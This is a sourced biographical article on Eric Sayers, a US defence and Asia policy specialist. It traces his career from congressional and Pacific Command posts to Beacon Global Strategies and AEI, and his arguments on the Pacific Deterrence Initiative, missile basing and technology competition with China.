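# Eric Sayers: career and public positions, from congressional staff and Pacific Command to Beacon Global Strategies and AEI

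## Who is Eric Sayers, and what did he do before and in government?

Eric Sayers is an American specialist in Asian security and defence policy. He is managing director at Beacon Global Strategies, a Washington firm that advises businesses on government policy and international affairs, and a part-time fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. Before Beacon he spent about seven years working for a congressman, for the Senate committee that oversees the US military, and for the admiral who commanded American forces in the Pacific.

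Most of the public facts about Sayers's career come from biographies published by his employers and hosts. The fullest is Beacon Global Strategies' staff page, *Eric Sayers*. Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, has a speaker biography, also titled *Eric Sayers*, with nearly the same wording, so it supplies his current title but little independent support for the rest. The other main source is *Conservative Players* (2019), a transcript of a September 2019 podcast interview from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The host, Mike Green, interviewed Sayers together with Zack Cooper of AEI and introduced both as good friends. In the interview, Sayers gives reasons for career moves that the biographies only list.

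In the table, "about" marks a date inferred from the posts on either side.

| Dates | Post or study | Basis for the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Until about 2007 | B.A. and M.A. in political science, University of Western Ontario | In graduate school in 2006–07; graduation years open |
| About 2007–09 | Research assistant, Heritage Foundation | Two years by his own account; in post in May 2009 |
| About 2009–10 | M.Sc. in strategic studies, S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, Singapore | One year by his own account; calendar years open |
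| About 2010–11 | Resident Sasakawa Peace Foundation Fellow, Pacific Forum | Came between Singapore and Congress; calendar years open |
| 2011–14 | Defence policy adviser to Representative Randy Forbes | Employer biography |
| 2014–16 | Professional staff member, Senate Armed Services Committee | Employer biography; starting month open |
| 2016 to about January 2018 | Special assistant to the commander, US Pacific Command, as a consultant | Years from an author page; end inferred from the next job |
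| January 2018 to present | Beacon Global Strategies | Employer biography |
| From September 2018, now ended | Adjunct senior fellow, Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | Start from a press release; end open |
| Start open, to present | Part-time fellow, AEI | Current biographies |

### Ontario, Washington, Singapore, Honolulu

Sayers was born in the United States to Canadian parents and studied in Canada. He told CSIS that his interest in Asia began in graduate school at Western Ontario in 2006 and 2007. The United States was then sending extra troops to Iraq, and his fellow students concentrated on the Middle East, but their classes covered the Second World War, the Cold War and theories of how great powers compete. Sayers wrote a literature review on the US-Japan alliance during Shinzo Abe's first year as prime minister, and concluded that Asia was the region where the questions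 from his classes applied.

Sources differ slightly on his degrees. Beacon and Pacific Forum list a B.A. and an M.A. from Western Ontario and an M.Sc. from Singapore. The Org's *Eric Sayers*, an entry in an online directory of company staff, lists the B.A. and the M.Sc. but not the M.A. The longer list is more believable because Sayers himself places his "grad school" at Western Ontario, before Singapore.

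Sayers's first Washington job was at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He says he wanted the research assistant's post because he would be working for Mackenzie Eaglen, a specialist in defence strategy and budgets who is now a senior fellow at AEI, according to George Mason University's *Mackenzie Eaglen*. He also told Green that his politics had always been conservative and that his views on alliances and defence spending matched Heritage's. For two years he worked on general defence policy rather than on Asia.

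In that job, Sayers co-wrote *Maintaining the Superiority of America's Defense Industrial Base* (Eaglen and Sayers, 2009). In May 2009, about six weeks after Defense Secretary Robert Gates proposed ending several weapons programmes, the paper urged Congress to think hard before letting the production lines close. Eaglen and Sayers noted that between 1990 and 2000 the number of companies developing fixed-wing military aircraft fell from eight to three, as did the number building large surface warships. When a line shuts with no successor, they argued, its engineers leave the trade, its smaller suppliers fold, and reopening it is expensive. They cited a Commerce Department estimate that closing the California plant that made the C-17 transport plane, restarting production at a new site and closing again after a short run would cost $5.7 billion.

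The F-22 fighter was their main example. Gates wanted to stop at 187 aircraft. Eaglen and Sayers replied that this would leave only about 100 available for operations at any one time, while the minimum fleet was 260 according to more than 30 studies. Some of their industrial figures were less reliable because they came from companies that stood to gain if the production lines stayed open. Lockheed Martin, which built both the F-22 and its successor, the F-35, estimated that the two planes shared about 75 percent of their suppliers, and Boeing provided the job numbers for its F/A-18.

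Asia is a side theme in that report, though it does come up. The authors worried about having too few F-22s for a war over Taiwan, and they wanted Congress to consider selling Japan an export version of the plane, which US law then blocked. (Heritage's website now labels Sayers a "Health Policy Fellow" beside the report. This is almost certainly an error, since the report's own author note has him as a research assistant in Heritage's foreign policy centre.)

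After Heritage he decided that a career in Asian security required living in the region. He took a one-year master's course at the Rajaratnam School in Singapore, followed by a fellowship named for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation at Pacific Forum, a non-profit foreign policy institute in Hawaii then called Pacific Forum CSIS. As a resident fellow, Sayers mainly researched the US-Japan alliance, maritime security and naval strategy. According to Beacon Global Strategies, he spent nine months of the fellowship travelling in Japan, China, the Philippines, Vietnam, Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore.

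The research came out two years later in the *Naval War College Review*, a journal of the US Navy's college for senior officers. In *The "Consequent Interest" of Japan's Southwestern Islands*, Sayers (2013) assessed the military value of the Ryukyus, the island chain that runs from Okinawa almost to Taiwan. He borrowed his method from Alfred Thayer Mahan, a late-nineteenth-century American naval strategist who judged an island base by its situation (how close it lies to important sea routes), strength (how well it can resist attack) and resources. Sayers gave resources little weight because modern ships can make their own fresh water and refrigerate their own food.

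Sayers rated the Ryukyus' situation very highly, citing three Chinese naval engineers who counted sixteen major straits that matter for China's access to the sea, eleven of them along this chain. The islands varied a lot in strength. Okinawa, a large island with many harbours and American bases, reminded him of what Mahan had written about Cuba, while Tarama, with 1,200 people and no defences, would be easy to blockade and hardly worth fortifying.

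He then listed the Chinese navy's known passages through the area, almost none of them before 2004. In November of that year a Chinese nuclear submarine crossed the Ishigaki Strait underwater, and in June 2011 eleven Chinese vessels went through the Miyako Strait, just south of Okinawa. Sayers suggested that Japan could defend Okinawa, Miyako, Ishigaki and perhaps tiny Yonaguni as a single chain, with sensors and missiles spread among the islands and forces able to move between them. He also recognised that the budget might prevent this, because Japan had for decades kept defence spending to about 1 percent of its economy, and new island defences would compete with fighters, patrol aircraft and missile defence for the same money. Spreading forces over many sites became a regular theme of his later writing about American defence in the Pacific.

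### Randy Forbes's office, 2011–14

When that article appeared, Sayers had worked in Congress for about two years as defence policy adviser to Randy Forbes, a Republican congressman from Virginia. He worked in Forbes's personal office, whose staff serve only that member, and had not yet joined a committee staff. A defence adviser in a personal office briefs the member before hearings and votes, drafts questions, letters and amendments, and meets officials, companies and interest groups who want the member's attention.

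This job had more reach than most such posts because Forbes sat on the House Armed Services Committee and chaired two of its subcommittees. He chaired Readiness, which deals with training, maintenance and bases, in 2011–12, and Seapower and Projection Forces, which deals with ships and long-range aircraft, in 2013–14. A subcommittee chairman calls hearings and shapes one part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy and authorises defence spending but doesn't provide the money. Beacon Global Strategies says Sayers "led" the personal office's defence work connected with both chairmanships. Personal offices are small, so that may mean only that he was the staff member who covered defence.

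Sayers remembers Forbes as a member who focused on China "before it was trendy". He told CSIS that he had seriously considered a doctorate after his master's, but chose Congress because Forbes offered a fairly senior role to someone in his twenties and cared about more than his own district. While working for Forbes, he also took part in CNAS's 2013 fellowship for younger national security specialists.

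### The Senate Armed Services Committee, 2014–16

Sayers then moved to the Senate as a professional staff member of its Armed Services Committee. A professional staff member is a policy specialist who works for one party's side of a committee and prepares hearings, briefings and draft legislation for its senators. The committee publishes which subjects each specialist covers, so this is the only part of Sayers's career that readers can check against official records.

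The February 2015 edition of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Majority and Non-Designated Staff* (2015) lists Sayers as one of fifteen professional staff members on the Republican side. He covered Pacific Command, foreign policy in Asia and the Pacific, and the Quadrennial Defense Review, a strategy document that the Pentagon then wrote every four years. The March edition of *Majority and Non-Designated Staff* (2015) lists the same three subjects for him. He led none of the subcommittee staffs. Colleagues covered many other subjects that bear on Asia: Jason Potter had shipbuilding, Rob Soofer missile defence, Cord Sterling the worldwide network of bases, and Adam Barker military aid to foreign forces.

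The lists also show that Sayers joined between March 2014 and February 2015. The Republican list of March 2014, printed with the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Majority and Non-Designated Staff* (2014), does not include him and assigns Pacific Command to Tom Goffus. His biographies give the year as 2014. They also put him on the "majority staff" from 2014 to 2016, advising Chairman John McCain, which cannot be right for the whole period. Democrats held the Senate through the end of 2014, and an archived *Committee Members* page from that Congress lists Carl Levin as chairman, James Inhofe as the senior Republican and McCain further down the minority side. McCain became chairman in January 2015, so if Sayers started in 2014, he started on the minority staff.

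*Eric Sayers*, an author page at the defence news outlet Defense One, gives the same job a grander title, "lead adviser" to the committee on the Indo-Pacific. That is fair if it means the Republican staff member who covered Asia. The Democrats had their own Asia staff member, Ozge Guzelsu, and a Republican staff director and policy director ranked above Sayers.

He also organised senators' official trips to Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Vietnam and Singapore, and travelled with them. Such trips do much to make a regional specialist useful, because the staff member arranges the meetings, writes the briefing papers and gets to know the foreign officials.

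Which laws he influenced is less clear. A good candidate is section 1263 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2016, the South China Sea Initiative, which Congress passed in 2015. It allowed the Pentagon to equip and train the maritime forces of Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam to better watch and patrol their own waters, and it authorised $425 million over five years. The measure fell under two portfolios, Sayers's on Southeast Asia and Barker's on military aid, so Sayers probably worked on it. But the biographies from Beacon, CNAS, Defense One and Pacific Forum do not credit him with this or any other provision, and the staff assignments alone do not show who drafted it.

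Speaking in 2019, Sayers said that nobody in Congress had cared about China five years earlier. Members who wanted to appear on the Sunday television programmes had to be well informed on Iran and the Islamic State, and he could not get them to concentrate on Asia. By 2019, he said, they were competing to introduce the next China bill, and the subject had widened from military matters to technology and finance. He named Senator Marco Rubio on capital markets, Senator Tom Cotton on 5G and Representative Mike Gallagher as leaders. The week he spoke, Rubio, a Republican, and Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, had given separate speeches on China that Sayers thought made almost the same argument. He now worried instead about what Congress would do with this attention.

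"No one cared" is an exaggeration, as his own praise of Forbes shows, but the staff lists give the claim some support. In the spring of 2014 neither party's committee staff had anybody working mainly on Asia. Goffus covered it for the Republicans along with Europe, Iraq, Afghanistan and the rest of the Middle East, and Guzelsu covered it for the Democrats along with environmental issues and export controls. A year later the Republicans had Sayers, whose only subject besides Asia was the Quadrennial Defense Review, while Guzelsu's mix of subjects stayed much the same. Part of the explanation is surely that the Republican staff grew from eight professional members in March 2014 to fifteen once the party held the majority, and a bigger staff can specialise more.

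### Pacific Command, 2016 to about January 2018

Sayers left the committee to work for Pacific Command, the US military headquarters for Asia and the Pacific, based in Hawaii. He had followed the command as part of his committee work. (The Pentagon renamed it Indo-Pacific Command in May 2018, after Sayers had left, though some of his biographies use the newer name.) Its commander was Admiral Harry Harris, a naval flight officer who had led the Pacific Fleet and who took over the command on 27 May 2015, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Retired Admiral Harry B. Harris Jr*. Harris had been in charge for at least seven months when Sayers joined.

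Sayers worked in the Commander's Action Group, a small staff that works directly for a commander on speeches, meetings and special projects, separate from the large departments that run intelligence, operations and supply. Harris had done similar work himself, writing speeches for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer. As special assistant to the commander, Sayers advised Harris on "strategic engagements and special initiatives" in the region and in Washington. This probably meant advising the admiral on whom to meet, what to seek from each meeting, and which projects deserved his personal time. Having just come from the Armed Services Committee, Sayers would have been especially useful for the Washington work, because the committee questions the commander each year and writes the Senate's version of the law that authorises the command's spending.

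Beacon and CNAS (2018) both specify that he held the post as a consultant, while Defense One calls him only "an adviser to the commander". A consultant can recommend and draft, but has no authority to give orders or make decisions on the commander's behalf. The biographies do not name any of the special initiatives.

### Changing jobs

Sayers joined Beacon in January 2018, and CNAS made him an adjunct senior fellow that September. CNAS announced his appointment together with that of Anthony DeMartino, a former Pentagon official who had also gone into consulting, and expected both to comment on current defence issues and do some research. Adjunct or nonresident fellows have a main job elsewhere and write articles, join panels or contribute to research on the side. The arrangement gives the think tank people with recent government experience at low cost, and gives the fellow a platform for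 public argument that an advisory firm does not offer. Titles for such positions, which include adjunct, nonresident and visiting fellow, are not very consistent. Beacon lists Sayers as an adjunct fellow at AEI, while Defense One calls him both a visiting and a nonresident fellow there on the same page.

Near the end of the 2019 interview, Green asked what Sayers would tell a graduate who wanted a similar career. The reply is printed under Cooper's name in the transcript, but it is clearly Sayers's, because the speaker has no doctorate and once worked for a member of Congress, while Cooper has a doctorate from Princeton. Sayers recommended Congress as a place to learn in one's mid to late twenties and warned against expecting to stay with one institution or one theme in this field. He had changed jobs every two or three years and had never kept one for longer than three and a half. He thought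 the mix of degrees, fellowships, think tanks and Congress had taught him both the theory and history of the region and how decisions get made inside government. The dates in the table match his account of changing jobs often up to 2018, but he has now been at Beacon for almost nine years.

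## What has he argued about US defence in the Pacific?

Sayers's main argument is that the United States spends readily on ships and aircraft for the Pacific but neglects the runways, fuel, munitions and missile defences they would need in a war there. He made this argument mostly while holding part-time think-tank posts. He was an adjunct fellow at CSIS in February 2018 and moved that September to CNAS, which put him in its Defense Program, then led by Elbridge Colby, a former Pentagon official. A year later, CSIS introduced him as a member of CNAS's Asia-Pacific Security Program.

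CNAS lists Sayers as a former fellow but doesn't say when he left. He was still there in May 2020, and a byline shows he was at AEI by January 2023. He probably stayed at CNAS until at least the winter of 2020–21, because it also lists his article on the challenge that China's technology posed for Joe Biden.

His usual outlet was War on the Rocks, a website for national security specialists, whose author page lists ten of his articles. Three bylines from 2018 and 2020 list his fellowship and former government posts but omit Beacon, which CNAS described as specialising in the defence sector. That affiliation was relevant to readers because he was arguing for more defence spending in the Pacific. The 2023 byline mentions Beacon.

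### The case for a Pacific fund

In *Assessing America's Indo-Pacific Budget Shortfall* (2018), Sayers concluded that Asia needed an "Indo-Pacific Deterrence Initiative". His model was what became the European Deterrence Initiative, a separate fund for exercises, stored equipment, better bases and help to allies that the Pentagon set up after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. He found little similar funding in Asia. The State Department had requested over $5 billion to help foreign militaries buy equipment and training, but only $42 million of it was for East Asia and the Pacific, about as much as for Tunisia alone. Congress gave $250 million for Ukraine's forces and $84 million for the whole Southeast Asian maritime programme that it had started in 2015.

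He set out his argument more fully in March 2020 in *The Case for a Pacific Deterrence Initiative*, written with Randall Schriver, who had been assistant secretary of defense for the region in 2018 and 2019 (Sayers and Schriver, 2020). They judged the Pentagon's commitment to a region on three timescales. Within one to six months, the defense secretary can move existing forces from one region to another. Over two to five years, the Pentagon can improve bases, ports, fuel and munitions stores, missile defences and command networks. New ships, aircraft and technologies take 10 to 15 years.

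They thought the Pentagon's record on deployments was poor, because month after month it kept sending aircraft carriers, patrol planes and missile defence batteries to the Middle East and Europe instead. They thought it was doing better on new weapons, though many of those would not arrive until the 2030s. They doubted that it deserved a passing grade on bases and supplies. They expected a Pacific war to be fought with whatever was already in place, since there would be little time to bring in bombers and tankers and even less to bring in ships.

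Bases lose out largely because the military services control most of the defence budget and prefer to buy platforms. The commander in Hawaii has to ask them to pay for projects such as a fuel depot. Legal caps on spending in the 2010s made this worse. The commands for Europe and the Middle East got around the caps with war funding voted outside the normal budget, but nobody offered that money to the Pacific.

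The European fund also responded to a crisis, and the administration launched it with Congress eager to follow. A Pacific fund would have to prevent a crisis, compete for money inside the ordinary budget, and rely on Congress to push it forward. Sayers and Schriver expected its reliance on Congress to make it "much less effective".

They asked Congress to begin in the 2021 budget at roughly the funding level of the European initiative's first two years, with every item listed in one table. Defense Secretary Mark Esper would then build a formal initiative into the 2022 request. The article is persuasive on why runways lose funding to destroyers. It is less persuasive in claiming that small sums spent on bases would do the most for the military balance in the near term, for which they offered no estimate.

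### From McCain's proposal to the 2021 law

By then the idea was three years old. In early 2017 John McCain proposed an Indo-Pacific Stability Initiative, which got only lukewarm support in the Pentagon. Sayers had left McCain's committee staff the year before and was working for Admiral Harris at Pacific Command. The command raised a similar idea in 2017 and, according to Sayers, was turned down. Given these jobs, he may well have had some part in the two proposals, but he has not claimed any in his articles.

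Senior members of Congress also backed the idea before the March 2020 article, as Sayers and Schriver themselves reported, so the article can't have put it on the agenda. James Inhofe, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Mac Thornberry, the senior Republican on its House counterpart, supported the concept, as did Senator Josh Hawley. Adam Smith, the House committee's Democratic chairman, had shown interest. Congress had also ordered Harris's successor, Admiral Philip Davidson, to report what the command needed through 2026.

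It may have supplied the name and some of the reasoning for the Pacific Deterrence Initiative. In *The Pacific Deterrence Initiative*, published on the same website eleven weeks later, Inhofe and Reed (2020) announced that they would write such an initiative into the NDAA for 2021. (Jack Reed was the committee's senior Democrat.) They too complained that the Pentagon bought modern platforms without the support these required, and said that more F-35 fighters would be little use without spare airfields, fuel and munitions nearby. Their name for the initiative became law, although the U.S. House of Representatives (2020) had an "Indo-Pacific Reassurance Initiative" in its bill.

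But anyone copying the European Deterrence Initiative could have arrived at that name. Inhofe and Reed do not mention Sayers or Schriver, and their main outside source on bases and logistics is Davidson's report. Other analysts were making the same case. Bowman (2020), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, called for an "Indo-Pacific Deterrence Initiative" in April. Defense News' *Pacific problems* (2024) credits a House committee aide, Kimberly Lehn, with helping to write the legislation. Air Force Times' *Inhofe, Reed back new military fund to confront China* (2020) described Sayers as an analyst who "has advocated for the fund", which seems about right.

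The proposed sums varied a lot. Defense News' *Senate panel OKs $6 billion military fund to confront China* gave the Senate committee's version as "nearly $6 billion", although its two yearly figures add up to $6.9 billion. The final amount for 2021 comes from the House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *FY21 NDAA Conference Report Summary*.

| Plan | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Europe's fund, from 2014 to early 2020 | $22 billion in total | Sayers and Schriver |
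| McCain, 2017 | $1.5 billion a year for five years | Sayers and Schriver |
| Sayers and Schriver, March 2020 | Similar to Europe's $985 million in 2015 and $789 million in 2016 | Sayers and Schriver |
| Davidson, April 2020 | $1.6 billion for 2021, then $18.5 billion over five years | Air Force Times |
| Thornberry, spring 2020 | $6 billion for 2021 | Air Force Times |
| Senate committee, June 2020 | $1.4 billion for 2021 and $5.5 billion for 2022 | Defense News |
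| Final law, for 2021 | $2.2 billion | House Armed Services Committee Democrats |

Sayers and Schriver had suggested the least initial funding of anyone. The Senate's $1.4 billion for 2021 was only $188.6 million more than the administration had already requested. In May 2020 Sayers told Air Force Times that the hard part would be winning over the appropriators, who provide the money, and then getting the Pentagon to include the initiative in its 2022 budget.

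### What the Pentagon put in it

He was right to worry, because the law created the Pacific Deterrence Initiative without a fund behind it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Pacific Deterrence Initiative* (2024), it works as a budget display, in which the Pentagon shows Congress how its ordinary spending serves the initiative's goals. Defense News reports that officials build the budget first each year, then look through it for items that help deter China and label them as part of the initiative.

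The first full request, for 2022, was $5.1 billion. Most of it was for weapons, including $2 billion for a destroyer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Pacific Deterrence Initiative* (2023). A destroyer can sail to any ocean, and it is the kind of long-term purchase that Sayers and Schriver had said already got plenty of money. Fifteen House members led by Mike Gallagher asked appropriators to fund Davidson's own $4.7 billion list instead, Marine Corps Times reported. Congress called the request "improperly focused" and raised the total to $7.1 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *Pacific Deterrence Initiative gets $2.1 billion boost in final NDAA* (2021).

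The Pentagon seems to have understood the task differently. An official presenting that budget in 2021 said the department had used the initiative "to highlight investments" aimed at China, according to the Pentagon's transcript. But in March 2022 the deputy secretary of defense tightened the rules, telling the services to leave out anything they could easily move between regions and to favour projects west of the International Date Line that would help deter China within five years.

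*Defense Budget* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, found that the services applied those rules differently. The Marine Corps counted most of its forces in the region, while the Navy counted almost none. The Air Force included training ranges in Nevada and Alaska. The total labelled as part of the initiative grew by about 94 percent between the 2022 and 2025 requests, but the auditors could not tell how much of this was new effort and how much was broader labelling. Officials from the services told them that the initiative was mainly an accounting tool and did not set priorities. The Pentagon accepted both recommendations, to clarify how it selects programmes and to consider the funded priorities of the command in Hawaii.

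Some members of Congress think the display works well as it is. It provides the clear table that Sayers and Schriver wanted, but they also wanted it to direct money to neglected needs, and GAO's evidence suggests it has done little to achieve this.

The label now covers more money than ever. The Department of War's *Pacific Deterrence Initiative* (2026) lists $10.1 billion for 2026 and requests $11.7 billion for 2027. About 30 percent of the 2027 request is for infrastructure, logistics and stored supplies, or 37 percent if Guam's missile defences are included. The largest category is exercises, training, experimentation and innovation, at $4.4 billion. The department expects the total to fall to $8.0 billion by 2031. This doesn't necessarily mean a loss of interest, since construction projects drop out of the count when they finish.

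### Missiles and where to put them

In his first article for War on the Rocks, *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and the Future...* (2018), Sayers argued for putting conventional missiles on land in places such as Guam, Japan and northern Australia. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 barred Washington and Moscow from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, even with conventional warheads. China had not signed, and Harris had testified that about 95 percent of its rocket force's missiles fell within that range.

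Part of his argument was that land-based launchers would add firepower for a fraction of the price of a destroyer, which cost about $1.8 billion and had 96 launch cells, some of which had to hold defensive weapons. The launchers would also free ships for other work. He argued that missiles able to reach China's interior would push Beijing to spend on defences there, and that launchers scattered among the islands would be harder to target than a few big bases. He listed Taiwan among the partners that might develop, buy or train with such weapons.

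General Paul Selva, then the second most senior US officer, had told senators that ships and aircraft could already threaten targets in China. Sayers replied that those ships and aircraft had too many other missions and carried too few missiles. He also dismissed the fear of provoking an arms race, since China already had so many missiles. He stopped short of demanding withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and set out other options, including renegotiating it and developing weapons that complied with it. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

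A harder problem is that most of his sites belong to other countries. In The Diplomat's *Getting the Pacific Deterrence Initiative Right*, Benjamin Rimland and Patrick Buchan of CSIS argued that allies were unlikely to accept American missiles aimed at dual-use targets on the Chinese mainland, because the hosts would gain little security and take the brunt of the retaliation. Rimland and Buchan preferred anti-ship missiles that could close straits. The London-based International Institute for Strategic Studies wrote in *Post-INF arms control in the Asia-Pacific* (2020) that such deployments could also strain relations with Australia, Japan and South Korea and bring China and Russia closer together.

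Sayers's partial answer was that a ballistic missile on Guam, which is American territory, could reach most of mainland China. But putting all the missiles on Guam would lose the advantage of scattering them.

His later version gave allies more say. In December 2020 he and Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, wrote *Seizing the Advantage in the Asia-Pacific*, a chapter of a longer FDD monograph. They proposed keeping mobile launchers on Guam and rotating them through Japan, the Philippines and Australia if those governments agreed. They also wanted new airfields on Pacific islands such as Palau, Yap and Tinian, and suggested moving fighters from Okinawa to northern Japan, out of range of most of China's shorter-range missiles. Because the attack submarine fleet was expected to shrink from 51 boats to 42 in 2027, they urged the Navy to work up to building three a year.

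Their proposed Pacific Deterrence Initiative would have received 1 percent of the defence budget, or about $7 billion at the time. The 2027 request for the initiative is larger in dollars but smaller as a share. It is about 0.8 percent of the whole defence request, which Just Security's *The Historic U.S. Defense Budget Request Needs a Sound Indo-Pacific Policy* puts at $1.45 trillion.

### Japan and the price of primacy

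In the 2019 CSIS interview, Sayers said that American policy in Asia should aim to get the region right rather than to get China right, and he leaned towards the view that Japan is the most important power there. In January 2023, when Prime Minister Fumio Kishida visited Washington, he and Zack Cooper argued in *Japan's Shift to War Footing* (Cooper and Sayers, 2023) that the United States and Japan were, for the first time in decades, seriously preparing for a major war in the near term.

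Cooper and Sayers pointed to Japan's plan to nearly double defence spending, to 2 percent of its economy over five years, and to a new permanent headquarters for its forces. The United States would also form a Marine regiment with anti-ship missiles on Okinawa, which they expected to operate around Miyako, Ishigaki and Yonaguni as well. In a 2013 article, Sayers had wanted Japan to defend much the same chain. He and Cooper warned that the Japanese public still had to accept higher taxes and that new missiles would take years to arrive. In the longer run they wanted a combined US-Japanese wartime command, which the alliance has never had.

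He combined support for allies and bases with a fairly modest view of American power. He told CSIS that the United States could not sustain its primacy in Asia without spending $1 trillion a year, which he thought impossible in the budget climate of 2019. He said Congress was not yet ready to hear this. He did not want a much larger budget, and thought $750 billion a year, with some growth over the next five or ten years, should be enough. He also did not think Washington should seek the end of the Chinese Communist Party. He wanted the United States to help countries such as South Korea and Singapore resist Chinese pressure over their own decisions, so that they would not feel they had to choose China.

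The budget climate has changed more than he expected. The $1.45 trillion request for 2027 is well above his figure, even after inflation. But it is still only a request, and China's forces have also grown since 2019, so primacy would presumably cost more now.

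## What are his roles at Beacon and AEI, and what has he said about technology competition with China?

Companies pay Beacon Global Strategies for advice on what governments are likely to do about security, trade and technology. Sayers made all the public comments on technology competition described below while working at the firm.

### What Beacon sells

Beacon Global Strategies lists eight practice areas, including defence and aerospace, technology policy, international trade, export controls and the Indo-Pacific. Most of the descriptions are vague, but the defence practice explicitly offers to help companies win sales at home and abroad.

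Beacon describes its clients as leading companies and global enterprises but does not name them. It says some are Japanese (Beacon Global Strategies, 2025). Michael Allen, Jeremy Bash and Andrew Shapiro founded the firm in 2013. It has since announced an investment from Lovell Minnick Partners, a private equity firm, after four years of backing from ICV Partners.

Beacon's clients pay largely for the experience of former officials. Semicon Leaders Asia's *Beacon Global Strategies Launches New Export Control Practice* (2026) reports that when Beacon opened the practice in January 2026, it hired Kevin Kurland, a former senior official at the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls. People also leave Beacon for government. Ivan Kanapathy left the White House's National Security Council staff in July 2021 and joined Sayers's practice at Beacon that year. Beacon Global Strategies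 (2025) announced that he returned to the council in January 2025 as senior director for Asia.

Sayers was a vice president at Beacon by September 2018, when CNAS announced his fellowship. In December 2021 Beacon launched its Indo-Pacific practice and put Sayers, by then a senior vice president, in charge. Beacon Global Strategies (2021) said that Washington's response to China was bringing tariffs, tighter export controls and limits on investment, and that companies would need help with the uncertainty. The firm also expected new business opportunities as the government invested in American technology.

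Sayers was a managing director at Beacon by August 2023. The firm has several managing directors, including its founders, although Pacific Forum calls him "the Managing Director" in its biography of him.

Sayers still led the Indo-Pacific practice in October 2025, when Zack Cooper joined it as a senior adviser. Cooper is his co-author and appeared with him in the 2019 CSIS interview. On 18 November 2026, Beacon Global Strategies announced a partnership with Vriens & Partners, another advisory firm, to offer companies combined advice on Washington and Asia. The partnership falls within the area Sayers leads, though he may not have negotiated it.

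### The AEI fellowship

Sayers was at CNAS in May 2020 and at AEI by January 2023, so his AEI fellowship presumably began between those dates. An article from February 2022 gives only his Beacon title, but he may have already joined AEI and left the fellowship out.

Sources variously describe Sayers as an adjunct, visiting or nonresident fellow at AEI. "Nonresident fellow" has the best support for 2023, because CNAS's *The Outbound Investment EO* used it in August and The Hill, a Washington political newspaper, used it in November. Other organisations' pages don't establish which title AEI itself prefers.

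### Federal research money and tariffs

In the 2019 interview with CSIS, Sayers argued that free-market conservatives needed to rethink the government's role in technology. His first employer, the Heritage Foundation, had long promoted free markets, deregulation and low taxes. Sayers thought this was a great approach when a country could keep its economic relations separate from its security. He argued that China had made that impossible by breaking down the barriers between its companies and its armed forces, a policy known as military-civil fusion, and that the federal government therefore had to invest in the research the United States needed to compete.

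He said he did not mean industrial policy, in which the government favours particular industries, and joked that the term was a dirty word. But he doubted that free-market conservatives had enough constructive things to say about China.

Sayers did not say how much the government should spend, or how officials would choose projects better than private investors do, which free-market critics usually doubt they can. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 went further than he had suggested. It pays for chip factories as well as research, and is industrial policy by most definitions.

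Sayers thought President Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods were not the best approach, but that they had given Washington leverage and put Beijing on the defensive more than he had expected. He said that if they led only to a "mini deal", they would have done a lot of damage to the world economy for a small gain. Cooper was more critical in the same conversation, because the tariffs were also hurting countries such as Singapore whose support the United States wanted. Washington and Beijing signed a limited trade agreement about four months later and left most of the tariffs in place.

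He gave the administration more credit for its attention to 5G mobile networks. He said that a decade earlier specialists would have been discussing China's anti-ship missiles, but now they worried that countries with Chinese-built networks would be open to pressure from Beijing.

### Working with allies

Sayers also wanted allies to resist that pressure together. Pacific Forum's *Forget Decoupling* proposed "collective resilience", in which Japan, the United States and like-minded governments would jointly reorganise parts of their economic ties with China. CNAS lists an article with nearly the same title by Sayers and Brad Glosserman, so the idea is presumably theirs.

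Governments later did some of this. The Biden administration negotiated technology controls with close allies important in chipmaking, as *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts. Brookings' *Can the United States, South Korea, and Japan boost resilience* cites US-Japanese cooperation on chip restrictions as a leading example, and notes that the G7 countries backed a collective response to economic coercion at their 2023 Hiroshima summit. But the cooperation had gaps. In 2023 the Dutch company ASML increased its sales of slightly older chipmaking machines to China, according to RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025). There is no sign that the article influenced any of these decisions.

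CNAS also lists *One Big Challenge for Biden?* under Sayers's name, but it is a news article by WIRED journalist Will Knight. Its suggestion that Trump's restrictions might speed up China's progress in AI and chipmaking (Knight, 2020) is therefore not evidence of Sayers's views.

In February 2022, Sayers and Kanapathy (2022) wrote in *America Is Showering China with New Restrictions*, a Foreign Policy article, that new limits on exports, imports, investment and financial securities were fundamentally reshaping U.S.-China economic relations. They thought Trump and Biden had taken much the same approach, with broad support in Congress, and expected the trend to continue through 2022. It continued that October, when the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

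The article reads more like a briefing for executives than an argument for or against the restrictions. It closely follows the case Beacon had made ten weeks earlier for hiring its new practice. Both authors gave their Beacon titles, so readers could see the connection.

### Limits on investment in China

The Biden administration issued an executive order on American investment in Chinese technology on 9 August 2023, according to CSIS's *A New National Security Instrument*. Export controls already covered goods, software and technology leaving the country, and the government could review foreign investment coming in, but it had no equivalent power over American money going out. The order covered semiconductors, quantum information technology and artificial intelligence.

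Two days later Sayers discussed the order at an online event held by CNAS and the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank. Another speaker, Peter Harrell, who had worked on international economics at the National Security Council, said the reasoning behind the order was that early investors bring young companies expertise as well as money, and China would find that expertise hard to replace. Sarah Bauerle Danzman of Indiana University said the government would ban some investments and require investors to report others, without reviewing each case individually. Passive investments would be exempt.

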